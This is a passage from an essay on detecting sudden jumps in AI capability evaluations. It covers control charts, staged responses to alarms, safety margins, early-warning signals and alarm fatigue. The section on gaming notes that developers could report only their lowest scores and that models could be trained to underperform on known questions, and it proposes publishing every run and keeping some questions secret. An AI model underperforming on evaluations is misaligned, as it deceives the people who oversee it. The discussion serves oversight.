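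The evidence for this design comes from factories. In 1982, Lucas found that adding the single-reading limit to CUSUM speeds up detection of large shifts. Lucas and Saccucci later found the same for exponential smoothing. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, quality engineers often run a CUSUM and a chart of raw readings side by side for this reason.

A monitor who wants a single chart could reasonably use exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.4, a simpler option that the chapter's figures also support. With the same interval of 370 checks between false alarms, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in 12.7 checks on average, compared with 43.9 for raw readings. Both take about two checks to detect a shift of three standard deviations.

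More elaborate combinations have a poor record. According to the chapter, adding several pattern rules to a chart makes false alarms far more frequent. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) finds that a CUSUM fed with smoothed readings works no better overall than a plain CUSUM.

Knoth (2021), in *Another look at synthetic-type control charts*, examined charts that need two signals close together before they raise an alarm. With one false alarm per 500 checks, ordinary exponential smoothing detected a shift of one standard deviation sooner than any of them. Some of the two-signal charts were faster for a shift of two standard deviations, but only when the change came early in the monitoring. This is evidence against waiting for two high quarterly readings, but it hardly applies to immediate reruns, because they take days rather than a quarter.

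### Publish raw readings beside smoothed ones

Publishing the raw readings takes almost no effort and lets outsiders undo the smoothing or fit a different trend, as dprkay did with METR's graph. Readers may overreact to a single noisy point, so each reading needs an error bar.

The publisher should also report failed and discarded runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* points out that a ranking based on completed runs can depend on which runs happened to finish.

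### Respond in stages

A monitor can use a sensitive alarm if the first response takes little effort. Quality engineers sometimes draw both a warning limit and an action limit on one chart. Riaz, Abbas and Does (2011) calculated pairs of these limits for CUSUM that all give the same interval between false alarms, then chose the pair that detects a change soonest.

An AI developer could respond to a first alarm within hours by restricting internal access to the model, keeping full logs, postponing the release decision and starting the extra runs. It would hold off on more disruptive steps, such as cancelling a launch or halting training, until it had finished those runs and a second test. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this order. But that alarm was justified, so the case provides little evidence of how well a developer would tolerate a series of false ones.

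An alert should take more evidence to cancel than to raise. Suppose it begins with one reading of 50 or more and ends with the first reading below 50. After a real jump to 52, 34% of readings fall below 50, so the alert will often end at the next check. If it ends only after three consecutive readings below 45, the chance that any given three readings wrongly end it is about 1 in 1,900.

Under the slow rule, however, a false alert would last 4.3 checks on average, which is more than a year with quarterly checks. Immediate reruns should therefore clear most false alerts, leaving the slow rule for those that remain. A weaker successor, such as Claude Opus 4.7 after Claude Mythos Preview, is also not a reason to cancel an alert.

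After cancelling an alert, the monitor should stay more sensitive for a while. Lucas and Saccucci note that a factory process is especially likely to be off target just after an alarm, because the repair may not have worked. For CUSUM, the textbook chapter suggests restarting the total halfway to the alarm line instead of at zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms shrinks only from 465 checks to 430.

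### How large should the safety margin be?

The safety margin is the gap between the alarm line and the level that the developer considers dangerous. In the worst case, a model scores just below the line, and capability then grows until the next test and keeps growing while the developer confirms the result. A jump may come on top of that growth, and the last reading may have been too low. Adding these up gives

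margin = growth rate × (test interval + confirmation time) + largest credible jump + noise allowance

Suppose a developer uses an index like the AECI, tests every three months and takes a month to confirm a result. At 29 points a year, four months of growth is 9.7 points. The developer allows another 5.8 points for a jump, which is how far Mythos Preview was above its trend. If a reading has a standard error of 1.5 points, allowing for two standard errors adds 3 points. The margin is then 18.5 points, or almost eight months of progress.

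| Situation | Growth | Jump | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly tests, one month to confirm, 13.6 points a year | 4.5 | 5.8 | 3 | 13.3 |
| The same schedule at 29 points a year | 9.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 18.5 |
| Monthly tests, one week to confirm, 29 points a year | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3 | 11.8 |
| The same, with a jump twice as large | 3.0 | 11.6 | 3 | 17.6 |

Faster testing and confirmation cut the margin by more than a third. A developer who applies safeguards at the first alarm can leave confirmation time out of the margin. The growth rate is also uncertain. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for Anthropic's current pace as about 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the old pace was 15 AECI points a year, four months of growth could add between 6.5 and 15 points.

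For a time horizon, the terms are factors, so they multiply. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months. Allowing a factor of 2 for the choice of tasks and another 2 for a jump gives a margin of about 8.6. A developer who considered 40 hours dangerous would have to act at 4.6 hours, a level that Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in November 2025. The margin is this large because the capability grows fast, is tested four times a year, and is measured imprecisely.

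The largest credible jump is the hardest term to estimate. A monitor can fit the growth rate to many readings and measure run-to-run noise by repeating tests, but its estimate of the largest jump depends on the most extreme event in a short record. Suppose a developer has made eight releases and sets its allowance at the largest jump among them. If the next four releases come from the same process, the largest of all twelve jumps is equally likely to occur at any of the twelve releases, so there is a 4 in 12 chance that one of the next four exceeds the allowance. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a record of 76 releases, or 19 years at one a quarter.

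The process doesn't stay the same for 19 years, or even for two, because training methods change. The record also contains only jumps that the tests of the time could measure. But a developer knows how much larger its next training run will be, which outsiders usually don't. If it plans a larger increase than ever before, it should allow for a bigger jump than any in its record.

### Signals that come before the jump

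Testing checkpoints during training may reveal a jump weeks before release, which would give the developer more time to prepare. Barez and colleagues caution that a clean result at a checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model, because a skill can appear with little further training.

Token probabilities are less dependable because they can jump too, as Baherwani and colleagues found. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise found that performance on the standard benchmarks MMLU and CommonsenseQA rose sharply only past a certain point, even when scored by probability.

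Repeated attempts can reveal a skill that a model rarely manages to use. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, it has a 61% chance of failing every question in a single pass through 100. Twenty attempts at each question would produce about ten successes in total. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues in one attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five, but only 15.5% in all five. They did not test whether the five-attempt score predicts the next model's ordinary score.

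Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a skill that a model doesn't yet show at all. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than usual, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point further. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, its prediction error on general text, and described the point of emergence as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

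E is the loss at which performance starts to rise above chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants to estimate. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Fine-tune several weak checkpoints on different amounts of task data.
2. Find the loss at which performance starts to rise for each amount.
3. Fit the formula to those points.
4. Extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model will show the skill without fine-tuning.

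They tested this on open models, using checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to forecast when models with 7 and 13 billion would acquire four skills. On MMLU, the forecasts worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than models needed to acquire the skill. The factor was up to 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on CoLA, a grammar test. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a factor of 4.3 gives eight months' warning and a factor of 1.9 gives about three and a half.

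Snell and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method on old benchmarks and small models, and they already knew when the skills would appear. They also made one forecast without knowing the outcome, that Meta's LLaMA 2 design would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check it, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Dangerous skills add another difficulty, because the developer would have to assemble training data for them.

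Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues for estimating rare harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. It takes the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries and extrapolates to up to 1,000 times more queries. This forecasts what an existing model will do at scale, rather than what the next model will be able to do. Barez and colleagues also say that nobody has yet demonstrated that the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's internal development, can predict a sudden change before it happens. For now, early signals are a reason to test more often, but they only weakly support shrinking the margin.

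### When to act on a single reading

Whether to act before confirmation depends on how likely the jump is and on what acting and waiting cost. Suppose that a jump from 40 to 60 occurs at one check in 20. A single reading then gives these probabilities:

| Reading | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much likelier the reading is after a jump than without one | 1 time | 5 times | 25 times | 121 times |
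| Probability of a real jump | 5% | 21% | 56% | 86% |

A reading of 50, exactly on the alarm line, is no evidence of such a jump because it is equally far from 40 and 60. A reading a few points higher is much stronger evidence.

Let p be the probability of a jump and t the number of weeks that confirmation takes. An unnecessary measure costs a per week, plus a one-off cost F. If the jump is real, each week without the measure does harm b. Acting before confirmation is better when

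p × b × t > (1 − p) × (a × t + F)

which means that p must exceed (at + F)/(at + F + bt). Suppose a is 1 and b is 9. Restricting access is easy to reverse, so F is about zero. Cancelling a launch has a large one-off cost, say 20.

| Measure | Act at once if confirmation takes 1 week | Act at once if it takes 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | above 10% | above 10% |
| Cancelling a launch | above 70% | above 23% |

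A reading of 52 implies a 21% chance of a jump, so the developer should restrict access immediately but not cancel the launch. After a reading of 54, it should cancel only if confirmation is slow. For measures that are easy to reverse, the confirmation time doesn't affect the decision, because the harm from acting and the harm from waiting both grow with it. For measures that are hard to reverse, waiting is worthwhile if confirmation is quick, which is another reason for immediate reruns.

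Even rough guesses about how bad a missed warning or a false alarm would be can favour a sensitive alarm. Barez and colleagues recount an argument by Biderman and colleagues about predicting whether a model will memorise a particular text. A missed warning means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so a forecaster should work hardest to avoid missed warnings.

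### Fatigue, cost, gaming and saturated tests

Sensitive alarms can wear people out. Monthly checks of 41 benchmarks give about one false alarm a month. If software reruns each suspicious test four times and alerts staff only when the average stays above the alarm threshold, staff will get a false alarm about once every two and a half years. That figure assumes the mix of errors in the first example. If errors in the test itself are larger, more false alarms will survive the reruns.

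A large developer can afford the reruns. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, so four extra runs of 500 tasks would take about 850 million. They acknowledge that such costs are a real burden for academic groups. Postponing a launch costs a company far more, and since no statistical method removes that cost, the best a monitor can do is keep the first response short and reversible.

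Developers may try to game a public alarm line. For example, a developer could run a test five times and report only the lowest score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of five is on average 4.7 points below their mean, enough to hide a modest jump. Publishing every run prevents this. Developers could also train a model to underperform on known questions. The alarm line can therefore be public, but some of the questions should stay secret, and an outside group should run them.

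Saturated tests are the hardest problem, because rerunning them doesn't help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

A developer should order a harder test as soon as its best model comes within one safety margin of the current test's ceiling. After that point, growth plus a single jump could put the next model above that ceiling before anyone measures it. If the harder test isn't ready in time, the developer can no longer use the old one to rule out danger and should apply at least the first-stage restrictions.
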